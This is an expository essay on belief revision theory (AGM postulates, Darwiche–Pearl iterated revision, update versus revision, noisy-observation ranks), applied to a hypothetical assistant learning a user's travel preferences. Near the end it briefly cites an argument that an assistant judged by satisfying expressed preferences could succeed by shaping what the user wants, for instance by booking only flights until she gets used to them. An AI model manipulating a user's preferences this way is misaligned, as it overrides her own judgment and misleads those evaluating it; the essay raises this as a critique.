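Suppose Ana writes in a single message that she prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the flight, and the flight to the train. The input is the conjunction of the three comparisons. No ranking is circular, so no hypothesis satisfies the input. Success requires every hypothesis in the revised state to satisfy the input, so the revised state is empty. The consistency postulate does not prevent this, since it applies only to consistent inputs.

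Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, define sphere-based revision so that the result is the whole language when no possible world satisfies the input. Freund and Lehmann note that the same result follows from closure and success without spheres.

There is only one inconsistent belief set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once an agent reaches it, all distinctions between its beliefs are lost and restoring consistency cannot recover them. An assistant that believed TBF before the circular message and another that believed FBT would therefore end up with the same belief set. The consistency postulate ensures that a further, consistent remark from Ana would take each of them out of it. But if their revision rule uses only the belief set and the input, their new beliefs could not depend on what they believed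 before the message.

If Ana had sent the three comparisons one at a time, the assistant would have stayed consistent. T ≻ B and B ≻ F agree with what it already believes, and F ≻ T would then lead it to BFT or FTB, as before. Whether the assistant's beliefs become inconsistent therefore depends on how she divides her feedback into messages.

The collapse also depends on assuming that Ana's preferences form a ranking. If the assistant counted the two circular patterns as hypotheses, giving eight in all, exactly one of the eight would fit her message, and the success postulate would require the assistant to believe that her preferences are circular. This belief is consistent, but it makes it hard to decide what to book, because whichever way of travelling the assistant picks, she prefers another.

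One remedy is to forbid contradictory inputs. Friedman and Halpern question what it could mean to learn a contradiction, and they note that several rules for repeated revision do not allow one as an input. The assistant would then have to check each message for contradictions before revising and decide what to do if it finds one. It could drop one of the three comparisons and revise by the other two, but it would not believe everything Ana said.

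### Rejecting what one is told

The usual objection to success is that rational agents sometimes refuse to believe what they are told. Garapa and colleagues suggest that the information may lack credibility or contradict highly entrenched beliefs. Friedman and Halpern describe a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5 kilogram textbook and a 500 milligram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One experiment probably won't make her give up her theory, but repeated experiments might. Similarly, if Ana had refused to fly for ten years and her assistant then received a message that she would rather fly, the assistant could reasonably suspect a mistake.

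AGM gives priority to the input because it assumes the agent has good reason to trust the input more than its old beliefs. Freund and Lehmann state this assumption explicitly and say that the policy is "obviously not the right one in every situation". They add that AGM deals with changing beliefs about a fixed world, so the reason cannot be that the world has changed.

Whether Ana's assistant has such a reason depends on where its old beliefs came from. If it inferred T ≻ F from her past bookings, it can reasonably trust her words more, since she may have taken the train only because it was cheaper. But if it learned T ≻ F from an equally clear remark she made last month, the two claims have the same source, so reliability gives no reason to prefer the later one. The most natural reason to prefer it is that Ana may have changed her mind, but AGM rules out that reason.

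The standard defence of success is that the assistant should not revise by everything it hears. As Friedman and Halpern explain, Gärdenfors takes a belief set to contain what the agent accepts, meaning what it treats as true, and the agent revises by a claim only after accepting it. On this reading the Pisa experiment isn't a counterexample. The scientist has not accepted that an object's fall time is independent of its weight, so she does not revise by that claim and success does not apply to it.

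Friedman and Halpern consider this reading reasonable, but they think people often forget that, on this reading, observing something is not enough for accepting it. This causes a problem for the argument that a value learner must accept the latest feedback. If the input is whatever Ana said, the premise that the rule satisfies success is open to the Pisa objection. If the input is whatever the assistant has judged acceptable, success is much easier to defend, but the premise that Ana's claim is the input is false whenever the assistant judges the claim unacceptable. The argument seems convincing only if "input" changes meaning between the two premises.

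### What vetting leaves unexplained

The defence saves the postulate by moving the decision about whether to believe Ana to an earlier step, which AGM does not describe. Suppose the assistant accepts a remark only if it is compatible with what it already believes. Every input that reaches the revision rule then satisfies success, but the assistant keeps believing that Ana's order is TBF however often she tells it otherwise. This assistant and one that accepts every correction both satisfy the revision postulates, although for a value learner the difference between them matters most.

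A good vetting step would also need much of the same information as revision. Friedman and Halpern point out that an agent's existing beliefs affect, in complex ways, whether it accepts an observation. To decide whether Ana's remark is credible, the assistant would have to weigh it against how firmly it believes T ≻ F, which its ranks already record. It is then unclear why vetting and revision should be separate steps.

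Observations about the physical world are easier to vet because there are often other ways to check them. The scientist can drop the books again or ask a colleague to. But most of the assistant's evidence about Ana's preferences comes from Ana. It can ask her whether she is sure, as Soares recommends when a learner notices an ambiguity, but her answer is another piece of feedback that needs vetting. At some point the assistant has to accept something she says or does without a further check, and the defence does not specify when.

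A vetting step that only accepts or rejects also discards information, because the revision rule treats a remark that barely passes the same as one that is beyond doubt, and a remark that just fails has no effect. If Ana mentions flying in five separate messages and the assistant judges each slightly too weak, it learns nothing from the five together. The scientist can be persuaded by repeated experiments only if she keeps some record of those that did not persuade her individually. Friedman and Halpern sketch a model of noisy observation that could provide such a record. In it, the agent combines how plausible a claim was beforehand with how plausible the observation would be if the claim were true or false. As they note, a single observation in this model may not be enough to make the agent believe the claim, so the model does not guarantee success.

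The assistant has to identify what information it has received before it can vet it. Lin lists three possible answers for testimony: that someone uttered certain words, that she said that something is the case, or that it is the case. If only utterances counted as information, contradictory inputs would be very rare, because it can be true both that Ana said one thing on Monday and that she said the opposite on Tuesday. Lin observes that a theory of repeated revision would then have little use. If the content of what she says counts as information, the theory covers her contradictions but does not explain how the assistant gets from her words to their content.

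## What a piece of feedback says: a fact, a report or a change of mind

Lin's three answers apply to testimony on any subject. Two more are possible when speakers describe their own preferences, because people change their preferences and can tell an assistant what to do regardless of what it believes about those preferences. When Ana says "I would rather fly than take the train", the assistant could take this in four ways.

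| Reading | Input |
|---|---|
| Fact | Ana prefers the flight to the train. |
| Report | Ana said that she prefers the flight to the train. |
| Change | Ana now prefers the flight to the train, whatever she preferred before. |
| Instruction | The assistant is to rank the flight above the train from now on. |

The examples so far have used the fact reading. An assistant can satisfy the success postulate under any of the four readings, since the postulate only requires it to accept whatever input it uses. Its beliefs about Ana's order can still differ depending on the reading.

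### Revising by what Ana said

Under the report reading, the input is a claim about Ana's words, so the hypotheses have to cover her words as well as her preferences. Suppose the assistant asks her to choose between the train and the flight. Pairing each of the six orders with each of the two answers gives twelve hypotheses. An answer that matches the order adds nothing to the order's rank. An answer that contradicts the order is a slip, such as a typing mistake, and adds one rank. TBF with the answer "train" therefore has rank 0, TBF with the answer "flight" has rank 1, and BFT with the answer "flight" has rank 2, which is BFT's original rank.

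Ana answers "flight", and the assistant revises by "Ana answered 'flight'". Grove's rule picks the most plausible hypothesis in which she gave that answer, which is that her order is TBF and she slipped. The assistant now believes that she answered "flight", as the success postulate requires, and it still believes that her order is TBF.

Before asking Ana again, the assistant discards the hypotheses in which she answered "train" and lowers the remaining ranks by the same amount so that the lowest is 0. If she keeps answering "flight", the ranks of the six orders change as follows.

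| Answers of "flight" | TBF | BTF and TFB | BFT and FTB | FBT | What the assistant believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Train over flight, firmness 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Train over flight, firmness 1 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Neither |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Flight over train, firmness 1 |

Success holds at every step, because the assistant always believes that Ana gave the answer she has just given. But each answer moves the assistant one rank away from T ≻ F and towards F ≻ T, and only the third makes it believe that she prefers to fly. Applying success to reports, together with a model of how often people slip, therefore gradually updates the assistant's beliefs about her preferences. After three answers, the ranks match those that Darwiche and Pearl's rule produced earlier from a single remark taken as fact.

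The number of answers needed to change the assistant's belief depends on how implausible a slip is, measured in ranks. If a slip has rank two, one answer leaves the assistant undecided and a second convinces it. If a slip has rank three, the first answer is enough. In general, a single answer overturns a belief only if the rank of a slip is greater than the firmness of the belief.

Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998), in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, work out in full the model of noisy observation that Friedman and Halpern sketched. Besides the rank κ(w) of each world w, it gives each observation r a rank κ(r | w) that measures how surprising r would be if w were the actual world. After observing r, the agent calculates

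κ′(w) = κ(w) + κ(r | w) − m

where m is the lowest value of κ(w) + κ(r | w) for any world. This is Bayes' rule translated into ranks. The formula relies on what they call the Markov assumption: how surprising a remark is depends only on the world, and not on earlier remarks or on the time. Ana's assistant then needs to store only the ranks of the six orders and not a transcript of every conversation.

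Under this assumption, the order of remarks does not affect the agent's beliefs. If Ana answers "flight" three times and "train" once, the assistant is undecided whichever answer came last. An assistant that took each answer as fact would believe the last one. Boutilier and colleagues call this an "overwhelming bias" towards the most recent observation.

Remarks that agree with the assistant's beliefs also make those beliefs firmer. If Ana's first answer is "train", the belief set stays the same, but the firmness of T ≻ F rises from 2 to 3, so it would take four answers of "flight" to reverse that belief. Friedman and Halpern argue for this kind of strengthening. They object to the assumption, common among belief revision theorists, that an agent should not change at all when it learns something it already believes.

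For comparison, suppose the assistant weights each order by 10 to the power of minus its rank, as before, and takes a true answer to be ten times as likely as a slip. The probability that Ana prefers to fly starts at about 2 per cent and rises to 15, 64 and 95 per cent after one, two and three answers of "flight". After two answers the ranks are tied, but flying is more probable because two of the three leading orders put the flight above the train.

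The report reading also addresses Friedman and Halpern's main complaint about AGM, that theorists defend postulates without saying whether the agent knows its observations to be true or weighs them against its existing beliefs. On this reading, Ana's assistant knows what she said but weighs the claim that she prefers to fly against its belief in T ≻ F. In a footnote, they suggest the same treatment for an unreliable sensor, where the agent takes the sensor's output as known and separately models how that output relates to the world.

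### When the error model is wrong

The gradual shift depends on each slip being a separate accident. Suppose Ana answers on a form whose two button labels might be swapped. That single fault could explain any number of wrong answers. If the fault adds one rank, TBF with a faulty form has rank 1 however many times she presses "flight", while BFT and FTB with a working form have rank 2. The assistant would therefore go on believing TBF. This is reasonable if the form is faulty, but if it works, Ana cannot change the assistant's mind by using it. An assistant that never considered a faulty form would instead believe, after three wrong answers, that she prefers to fly.

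Boutilier and colleagues give a similar example about salaries. An agent sends one person several questionnaires and expects most people to exaggerate. Someone who earns $50,000 might claim $60,000, then $70,000, then $80,000, while someone who earns $40,000 might claim $60,000 every time. After a first answer of $60,000, the agent believes the salary is $40,000 or $50,000. After a second answer of $70,000, it settles on $50,000, a figure the person never gave. The agent infers this from how the answers change, which a model with independent errors would ignore.

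Even when slips are independent, the assistant can misjudge how likely they are. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They were less consistent on choices where more considerations conflicted.

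Ana's assistant assigns one rank to every slip, which ignores this difference. Suppose instead that the rank of a slip is the number of places separating the two options in her order. Confusing the train with the flight then has rank two under TBF but only rank one under BTF or TFB, where the two are neighbours. After one answer of "flight", five of the six orders are tied and the assistant has ruled out only FBT, the order least like its original belief. A second answer of "flight" convinces it that she prefers the flight to the train.

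A model of errors can make a report count as evidence against what it states. In another version of the salary example, people who earn over $100,000 usually leave the question blank, and people who earn $90,000 are more likely to report $100,000 than people who earn that much. The report has rank 3 if the person earns at least $100,000 and rank 2 if not. After k such reports the totals are 3k and 2k, so each repetition strengthens the agent's belief that the person earns less than $100,000. Boutilier and colleagues consider this the correct conclusion for the survey. But if Ana's assistant wrongly assumed that she talks about flying mostly as a joke, each correction would strengthen the belief she was trying to correct. The assistant would still satisfy success, because it would always accept that she had said the words.

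To exclude such cases, Boutilier and colleagues define a credible model as one in which the report of a claim is less surprising in every world where the claim is true than in any world where it is false. They prove that in a credible model, one report is enough to convince an agent that does not already disbelieve the claim. If the agent does disbelieve it, some finite number of reports will be enough, as long as some sequence of observations could make the claim plausible. The model with slips of one rank is credible, but the model with the faulty form is not, because the fault makes "flight" as likely an answer under TBF as under BFT.

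They also give two conditions that together guarantee credibility. In each world, true reports must be less surprising than false ones, and the chance that a question comes up must not depend on which world is actual. The salary model meets the first condition but fails the second, because high earners skip the question. An assistant that asks Ana about the train and the flight at times fixed in advance is more likely to meet the second condition than one that waits for her to speak up. If it waits, she may comment only when a booking annoys her.

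Neither condition guarantees that the agent will believe a claim after a single report. To guarantee this, Boutilier and colleagues have to assume that false reports are impossible, which amounts to giving a slip an infinite rank. The agent then believes every claim as soon as it observes the report. Treating feedback as a fact is therefore the same as treating it as a report that cannot be false.

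### When Ana changes her mind

Both readings assume that Ana's order stays the same while the assistant learns about it. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) separates revision, which is for new information about a static world, from update, which brings beliefs up to date when the world has changed. Update keeps the success postulate but treats the agent's other beliefs differently.

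Suppose the assistant believes that Ana avoids either flights or buses, but not both, and doesn't know which. If she tells it that she avoids flights, revision eliminates the hypothesis that she avoids only buses, and the assistant concludes that she does not avoid buses.

Now suppose that she has an ear operation that makes flying painful, so she avoids flights from now on. If she already avoided flights, nothing changes and buses are still fine. If she avoided buses, she now avoids both. The operation isn't evidence for either case, so the assistant should believe that she avoids flights and have no opinion on whether she avoids buses.

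Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule produces this result by treating each hypothesis separately:

[K ⋄ p] = the union, over every hypothesis w in [K], of the hypotheses closest to w that make p true

Every hypothesis in the union makes p true, so update always satisfies success. But it violates vacuity. "Ana avoids flights" is consistent with the assistant's old beliefs, so vacuity requires the assistant to keep its belief that she avoids exactly one of the two, and update gives up that belief.

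*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) uses an example of the same form. An agent outside two rooms believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If the agent sees a photograph showing the light on in room B, it concludes that the light in room A is on too. If it instead watches a robot walk into room B and trigger the motion sensor there, it learns nothing about room A.

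If Ana says "I have started avoiding flights", she also implies that she did not avoid them before. She must then have been avoiding buses, and she probably now avoids both. Update cannot yield this conclusion, because its input contains only the claim that she avoids flights now. Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision and update both require the assumption that an observation carries no information beyond its content. Their example is a trekker in Nepal who learns that it is raining in Boston, and who might also conclude from getting this news that cable television has reached Nepal.

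Revision and update can agree when the assistant is certain of Ana's whole order. The orders closest to TBF that put the flight above the train are BFT and FTB, so the assistant ends up with the same two orders whether Ana is correcting it or has changed her mind. Bonanno cites an earlier result by Pavlos Peppas and colleagues that, for a fixed set of beliefs, revising is "much the same as updating". The two rules can give different results once the assistant considers more than one order possible. If Ana then says that the bus is now her second choice, the closest fitting order to both BFT and FTB is FBT. Update leads to FBT and preserves what she said about flying, whereas conservative revision went back to TBF after the same remark earlier.

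With update, the assistant can also treat every remark as known to be true, even when Ana contradicts an earlier one. As Friedman and Halpern point out, both remarks can be true if the world changed in between.

The drawback is that update attributes every surprise to a recent change. In Friedman and Halpern's analysis, it favours histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible. Suppose the assistant decided in January that Ana prefers the train, and she says in December that she would rather fly. Under update, the assistant concludes that she changed her mind shortly before she spoke. It still believes she wanted every train it booked during the year, and never considers that it might have been wrong in January.

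Update also cannot recover from a contradiction. If Ana's circular message has left the assistant with an inconsistent belief set, revising by her next sensible remark restores consistency, but updating by it does not, because update works from the hypotheses the assistant considers possible and there are none left.

One alternative is to keep revision and put dates in the claims. Friedman and Halpern say that revision requires only that the truth of propositions stay fixed, so the world itself can change. "Ana preferred the train on 1 March" meets this requirement because its truth doesn't change if her preference later does. If Ana says one thing in March and the opposite in April, the assistant can believe both remarks without contradiction. It then needs to judge how likely her preferences are to last from one month to the next.

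Bonanno suggests a different interpretation of both operations. In his models, the agent believes q after revising or updating by p exactly when it already believes the conditional "if p is (or were) true, then q is (or would be) true". Success then holds because p is true in all the nearest situations in which p is true. He argues that this casts doubt on the usual view of revision and update as responses to new information. If K ∗ p describes what follows from supposing p, the postulate gives Ana's assistant no reason to believe that she prefers flying just because she said so. It only requires the assistant to include that preference when working out what would follow from it.

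### Telling a change from a slip

An assistant that uses dated claims can consider slips and changes of mind together. Suppose that a slip adds one rank, a change of mind adds three, and the assistant starts with its usual ranks. It asks Ana about the train and the flight seven times. She answers "train" three times and "flight" four times. The assistant adds up the ranks for each explanation of her answers and believes the one with the lowest total.

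| Explanation | Three "train", then four "flight" | Train, flight, train, flight, flight, train, flight |
|---|---|---|
| She preferred the train throughout | 4 | 4 |
| She preferred the flight throughout | 5 | 5 |
| She changed from the train to the flight | 3 | 5 |

If the "train" answers all come first, the assistant concludes that Ana has changed her mind. If they are mixed in with the others, it concludes that she prefers the train and slipped four times. The sequence of her answers made no difference when her preferences were assumed to be fixed, but it is now the main evidence of a change. The conclusion that she slipped is only one rank ahead of its rivals, and it depends on the assistant's original confidence that she prefers the train. A longer gap between questions would be a good reason to treat a change as less implausible.

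Keswani and colleagues studied how much such changes affect systems trained on people's choices. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers from each session and measured how often that participant's models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between two sessions grew, which would not be expected if people were only making random slips at a constant rate. Some participants changed because they came to consider fewer features of the patients. Others changed with no clear pattern, perhaps because of tiredness or the time of day.

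Models trained to predict people's answers had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for participants whose answers and models were unstable than for stable participants, and the errors for the unstable group increased over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they admit that a record of choices is poorly suited to showing why somebody changed. A person who stops considering a feature may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may just be bored with the survey. The study lasted at most two weeks and used imaginary patients, so it does not show how often people change their minds over several years, which would matter more to Ana's assistant.

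The design could be used to estimate the penalty for a slip. People face the same choice twice within a session, with little time to change their minds, so differences between their two answers are mostly slips. Any additional disagreement between sessions is evidence that they changed their minds.

A system can correctly detect a change in someone's preferences without knowing what caused it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises methods that align a system with a snapshot of someone's preferences, because a snapshot can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. It also argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could do well by shaping what people want. For example, if an assistant booked Ana only flights for a year, she might grow used to them. Her remark that she would rather fly would then be true, and an assistant that accepted it would satisfy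 the success postulate and hold a correct belief, but this would not show whether her preference would have changed without the assistant's influence.

### Instructions to adopt an ordering

If we read Ana's remark as an instruction, it changes the ranking that the assistant uses to book her travel, but it need not change what the assistant believes about her. Haret and Wallner designed their method, which appeared earlier for the tie between T ≻ B and B ≻ F, for this kind of case. They assume that the new preferences come from an authoritative source and that the agent must take them at face value. One of their examples is a user who tells a website how to order its search results.

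The method starts from a complete order of the options, but the instruction may rank only some of them. The direct comparisons are those between neighbours in the order, such as T ≻ B and B ≻ F in TBF. Haret and Wallner propose four postulates.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The result contains the whole instruction, adds only direct comparisons from the old order and whatever follows from them, and has no cycles. |
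| P2 | The agent keeps every comparison that is not in a cycle with the instruction. |
| P3 | Following two instructions at once yields no comparison that the agent would lack after following the first and simply adding the second. |
| P4 | If adding the second creates no cycle, following both at once loses nothing from that result. |

P1 covers closure, success, inclusion and consistency in AGM, and P2 covers vacuity. P3 and P4 correspond to superexpansion and subexpansion. P1 is stricter than its AGM counterparts in one respect. If the assistant is told to rank the flight above the train, it may also rank the flight above the bus only if it keeps T ≻ B, because otherwise nobody has expressed an opinion on how the flight compares with the bus.

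P3 and P4 hold only under a condition that Haret and Wallner call coordination. Suppose Ana's order is train, bus, flight, car, and the assistant treats train over bus as the most important direct comparison, bus over flight as the next and flight over car as the least. When Ana tells it to rank the car above the train, it keeps the first two comparisons, drops the third and arrives at car, train, bus, flight. If she also tells it to rank the flight above the train, it can no longer keep both train over bus and bus over flight. It drops bus over flight, so it can restore flight over car, and arrives at flight, car, train, bus. The second instruction has brought back a comparison that the first one removed, so P3 fails. Two instructions are coordinated if the second never rules out a combination of old comparisons in this way, unless it directly settles one of them.

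The main theorem resembles Grove's. For coordinated instructions, any ranking of the direct comparisons by importance produces a method that satisfies all four postulates, and every method that satisfies them behaves as if it followed such a ranking. The result is always a complete order if the ranking has no ties, but ties may leave some options unranked. Since the method only accepts complete orders as a starting point, the assistant could then be unable to apply Ana's next instruction. Haret and Wallner say it is unclear whether their operation can be repeated in such cases.

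Haret and Wallner credit Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 article *Changes in preference* and his later work with Till Grüne-Yanoff for explicitly linking preference change to belief change. They say earlier work lacked an account in which a ranking of the comparisons themselves determines which ones the agent gives up.

Success is easier to defend for instructions than for facts. The Pisa objection was that a report might be false, which an instruction can't be. The assistant might still have misheard the instruction, or someone other than Ana might have sent it. Ana might also lack authority over the matter, if her employer sets the travel budget. Haret and Wallner assume the source's authority, so their postulates don't address these doubts.

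### The cost of choosing the wrong reading

If Ana types "flight" by mistake and the assistant takes her remark as fact, it might book the option she likes least. Under Darwiche and Pearl's rule, a single remark that she prefers the train is enough to bring the assistant back to TBF. The report reading would have prevented the mistake, but it makes Ana say the same thing three times when she means it. The fact reading is probably the better choice for a refundable ticket, but the repetition is worthwhile if she can't return the ticket.

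Confusing facts with changes does more damage to the assistant's other beliefs. In the flights and buses example, if the assistant mistakes the effect of Ana's ear operation for a long-standing preference, it concludes that she is happy to take buses, when she may now avoid both. It may also stop trusting past bookings that were accurate evidence at the time. The reverse mistake is harder to notice. If Ana has always avoided flights and the assistant thinks this is new, it learns nothing about buses and keeps relying on whatever led it to misjudge her.

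An instruction can also be mistaken for a fact. Suppose Ana's employer pays only for flights this month and she tells the assistant to rank the flight first. An assistant that infers she prefers flying will book a flight for her summer holiday as well. If it instead treats a remark about her preferences as a mere instruction, it books what she asked for but doesn't use the remark to predict what else she might want.

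Ana's wording sometimes shows which reading is right. "I have always hated trains" suggests a fact, "these days" a change, and "for this trip" an instruction. The circumstances help too, since a message sent during a rail strike may reflect the strike more than her preferences. When neither is enough, the assistant can ask a question whose answer depends on which reading is right. "Did you prefer flying last year too?" separates a fact from a change, and "Is that just for this trip?" separates an instruction from both. These questions are more useful than asking her to repeat herself, because if she has misunderstood the choice, she is likely to give the same wrong answer again, while a different question gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

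## Repeated feedback under rules that always accept the latest input

Ana will keep giving feedback for as long as the assistant books her travel, so each revision has to leave the assistant able to revise again. AGM gives little guidance on this because its revision operation returns only a belief set, while Grove's rule needs a whole system of spheres. After the input F ≻ T, the assistant believes that Ana's order is BFT or FTB. These two orders form the innermost sphere of its new system, but the eight postulates don't determine where the other four go. Counting ties, there are 75 ways to arrange them.

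Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, say that AGM does not specify what happens to an agent's ordering after a revision. They report that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some say that the ordering disappears with the old beliefs, which makes a further revision impossible. Others say that the ordering changes along with the beliefs and needs its own axioms.

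An engineer could avoid the question by attaching one fixed system of spheres to each belief set. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, call such a learner memory-free, because its next beliefs depend only on its present beliefs and the new input. They say that AGM's notation originally had this meaning, and that this reading causes severe problems once revisions repeat. A memory-free assistant that believed Ana's order was TBF would always respond to F ≻ T in the same way, whether she had never mentioned flying before or had gone back and forth about it for a year.

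### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect an agent's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned something further. They added four postulates, equivalent to four conditions on how the ordering of hypotheses changes when the agent revises by p.

| Condition | Requirement |
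|---|---|
| CR1 | Two hypotheses that both make p true keep their relative order. |
| CR2 | Two hypotheses that both make p false keep their relative order. |
| CR3 | If a hypothesis that makes p true was more plausible than one that makes p false, it remains more plausible. |
| CR4 | If a hypothesis that makes p true was at least as plausible as one that makes p false, it remains at least as plausible. |

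For the input F ≻ T, CR1 keeps BFT and FTB level with each other and ahead of FBT. CR2 keeps TBF ahead of BTF and TFB, which stay level. CR3 and CR4 add no constraint here, since every order with the train above the flight started ahead of every order with the flight above the train. This leaves five of the 75 arrangements, which differ only in the position of FBT. It can go ahead of TBF, level with TBF, between TBF and the pair BTF and TFB, level with that pair, or last.

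CR2 is the most criticized condition. It implies that if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the earlier one. Suppose Ana says that the flight is her first choice, and then that she would rather take the train than fly. The assistant goes back to TBF and believes again that she ranks the bus above the flight. But her first remark put the flight above the bus, and she never withdrew that part of it. The order TFB would have been consistent with that part. Delgrande and colleagues call this postulate controversial, and it is the only one they examine that does not follow from their account of repeated revision.

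*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* describes the approach as still dominant despite well-documented shortcomings. It also proves that the postulates exclude a class of intuitive rules, including Mukesh Dalal's, which measures the distance between possible worlds by counting the basic sentences on which they differ. An assistant using Dalal's rule would recount the differences after each revision. Once it believed BFT or FTB, it would place FBT, BTF and TFB one step away and TBF two steps away. TBF would then fall behind BTF and TFB, which violates CR2.

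If Ana then said that the bus was her second choice, this assistant would conclude FBT, which fits both remarks. But this result depends on the order of her remarks. If she mentions the bus first, that remark agrees with TBF and changes nothing. F ≻ T then leads the assistant to BFT or FTB, neither of which puts the bus second, because the assistant is memory-free and keeps no record of the earlier remark.

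### Natural revision, lexicographic revision and the rank shift

The three rules compared earlier satisfy success and the four Darwiche–Pearl conditions. Lin's conservative revision moves to the front only the most plausible hypotheses that fit the input. It is the same rule as Craig Boutilier's natural revision, and Baltag and colleagues call it minimal revision.

Lin's radical revision, also known as lexicographic revision, puts every hypothesis that fits the input ahead of every one that does not. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that this requirement, together with CR1 and CR2, uniquely determines the new ordering.

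The rank shift, Darwiche and Pearl's own rule, works on ranks:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p) if w makes p true

κ′(w) = κ(w) + 1 if w makes p false

The hypotheses that fit the input drop together until the best of them reaches rank 0, and all the others rise by one.

Ana first said that she would rather fly than take the train, and then that the bus was her second choice. After both remarks, natural revision led back to TBF, lexicographic revision led to FBT, and the rank shift left the two tied. The results differ because the rules differ in how far they move FBT, which fits the first remark but started at rank 3. They also depend on which remark comes first.

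| Rule | Ranks after both remarks | Orders still possible | Orders still possible if she mentions the bus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | TBF 0, BFT and FTB 1, BTF and TFB 2, FBT 3 | TBF | BFT, FTB |
| Lexicographic revision | FBT 0, TBF 1, BFT and FTB 2, BTF and TFB 3 | FBT | FBT |
| Rank shift | TBF and FBT 0, BFT and FTB 1, BTF and TFB 3 | TBF, FBT | BFT, FTB, FBT |

Baltag and colleagues distinguish two standards for learners. A weakly data-retentive learner believes the latest input, a condition they compare to the success postulate. A strongly data-retentive learner believes every input so far. When all the inputs are true, lexicographic revision meets the stronger standard and natural revision does not. In the table, the lexicographic assistant believes both of Ana's remarks whichever comes first, while the natural assistant always stops believing the earlier one.

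The result also depends on how Ana divides up her remarks. Suppose she says separately that she ranks the flight above the train and the flight above the bus, and then takes back only the comparison with the train. Under lexicographic revision, the assistant concludes TFB, which keeps what she said about the bus. The rank shift leaves TFB and TBF tied, and natural revision still returns to TBF. When she made both comparisons in a single remark, as in the CR2 example, all three rules led to TBF.

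### Which result suits a learner of values

After Ana's two remarks, the natural assistant books a train. That choice is hard to defend if both remarks were deliberate, since the assistant drops her preference for flying only because it had already ranked FBT as the least plausible order.

Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, accept Darwiche and Pearl's arguments against natural revision and extend them by defining a class of admissible rules, under which the agent never completely ignores the second most recent input. They show that this class contains lexicographic revision, the rank shift and their new rule, restrained revision, but not natural revision. Restrained revision resembles natural revision, except that it also breaks ties among the remaining hypotheses in favour of those that fit the input.

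Restrained revision helps when Ana says first that she would rather fly than take the bus, and then that she would rather fly than take the train. An assistant using natural revision ends up with BFT and FTB tied, so it no longer believes her remark about the bus. Under restrained revision, that remark has already broken the tie, and the assistant concludes FTB. But in the original example, FBT was strictly behind TBF, so there was no tie to break. Restrained revision therefore also returns to TBF, and admissibility is not enough to preserve Ana's first correction.

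The rank shift leaves the assistant undecided between two opposite orders. If each has probability one half and the options score 2, 1 and 0 as before, the train, the bus and the flight all have an expected score of 1. Asking whether Ana prefers the train or the flight would raise the expected score to 2. But she has already answered that question and would reasonably wonder why the assistant is asking again.

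Lexicographic revision gives the order that fits everything Ana said, but it can fail when one of her remarks is a slip. Suppose her real order is TBF, but she types "flight" for "train" in her first message without noticing, then correctly says that the bus is her middle choice. The lexicographic assistant concludes FBT, the exact reverse of her order, while the natural assistant gets it right. Which result to prefer therefore depends on how likely it is that Ana's first message was a mistake, and none of the three rules represents that probability.

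The comparison changes if Ana notices the slip and corrects it at once. Suppose she later adds that she would rather take the bus than the train, so her real order is BTF. The lexicographic assistant concludes BTF. The natural assistant concludes BFT, which puts the flight above the train again, because the corrected slip has left BFT ahead of BTF in its ordering. The rank shift leaves BFT and BTF tied, so the slip still affects its result even though Ana has withdrawn it.

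The rank shift records how often Ana repeats herself, but only until she contradicts herself. If she says ten times that she would rather fly than take the train, TBF rises to rank 10. One contrary remark brings it back to 0, and the assistant then has the same ranks as if she had stated the preference only once before contradicting it. Rules that shift confidence by degrees can keep the information about repetition.

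Delgrande and colleagues trace the difficulty to what counts as an input. On one view, the ordering is background knowledge and the inputs are facts about the case at hand, taken as certain, so a new observation about Ana gives no reason to change the ordering. The assistant should apply its original spheres to everything she has said, and the only preference order that fits both remarks is FBT.

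On another view, the ordering and the inputs are both uncertain evidence about a fixed world. The success postulate then amounts to a claim that the latest evidence is the most reliable, since the latest input overrides any earlier one that conflicts with it. Delgrande and colleagues see no reason to believe this in a world that does not change. If three friends leave messages on an answering machine about a party, the order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians may even trust an older report more, because its author was closer to the event.

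They propose that the agent assign a reliability level to each piece of information, including its prior beliefs, and merge them all, giving precedence to the more reliable items. If the assistant trusted both of Ana's remarks more than its prior beliefs, it would conclude FBT whichever remark came first. If it trusted its prior beliefs more, it could keep TBF and not believe that she would rather fly, which the success postulate does not allow.

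### Whether feedback can undo any ordering

A mistaken ordering is more serious than a mistaken belief, because it affects how the assistant interprets everything it hears later. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, studies which orderings an agent can reach from a given ordering through some sequence of inputs. He calls these possibilities abilities, in contrast to postulates, which constrain each single revision. A flat ordering ranks all hypotheses as equally plausible. His terms apply to Ana's case as follows.

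| Ability | What some sequence of inputs can do |
|---|---|
| Correcting | Put any chosen hypothesis ahead of any other |
| Learnable | Turn the flat ordering into any ordering |
| Damascan | Reverse the whole ordering |
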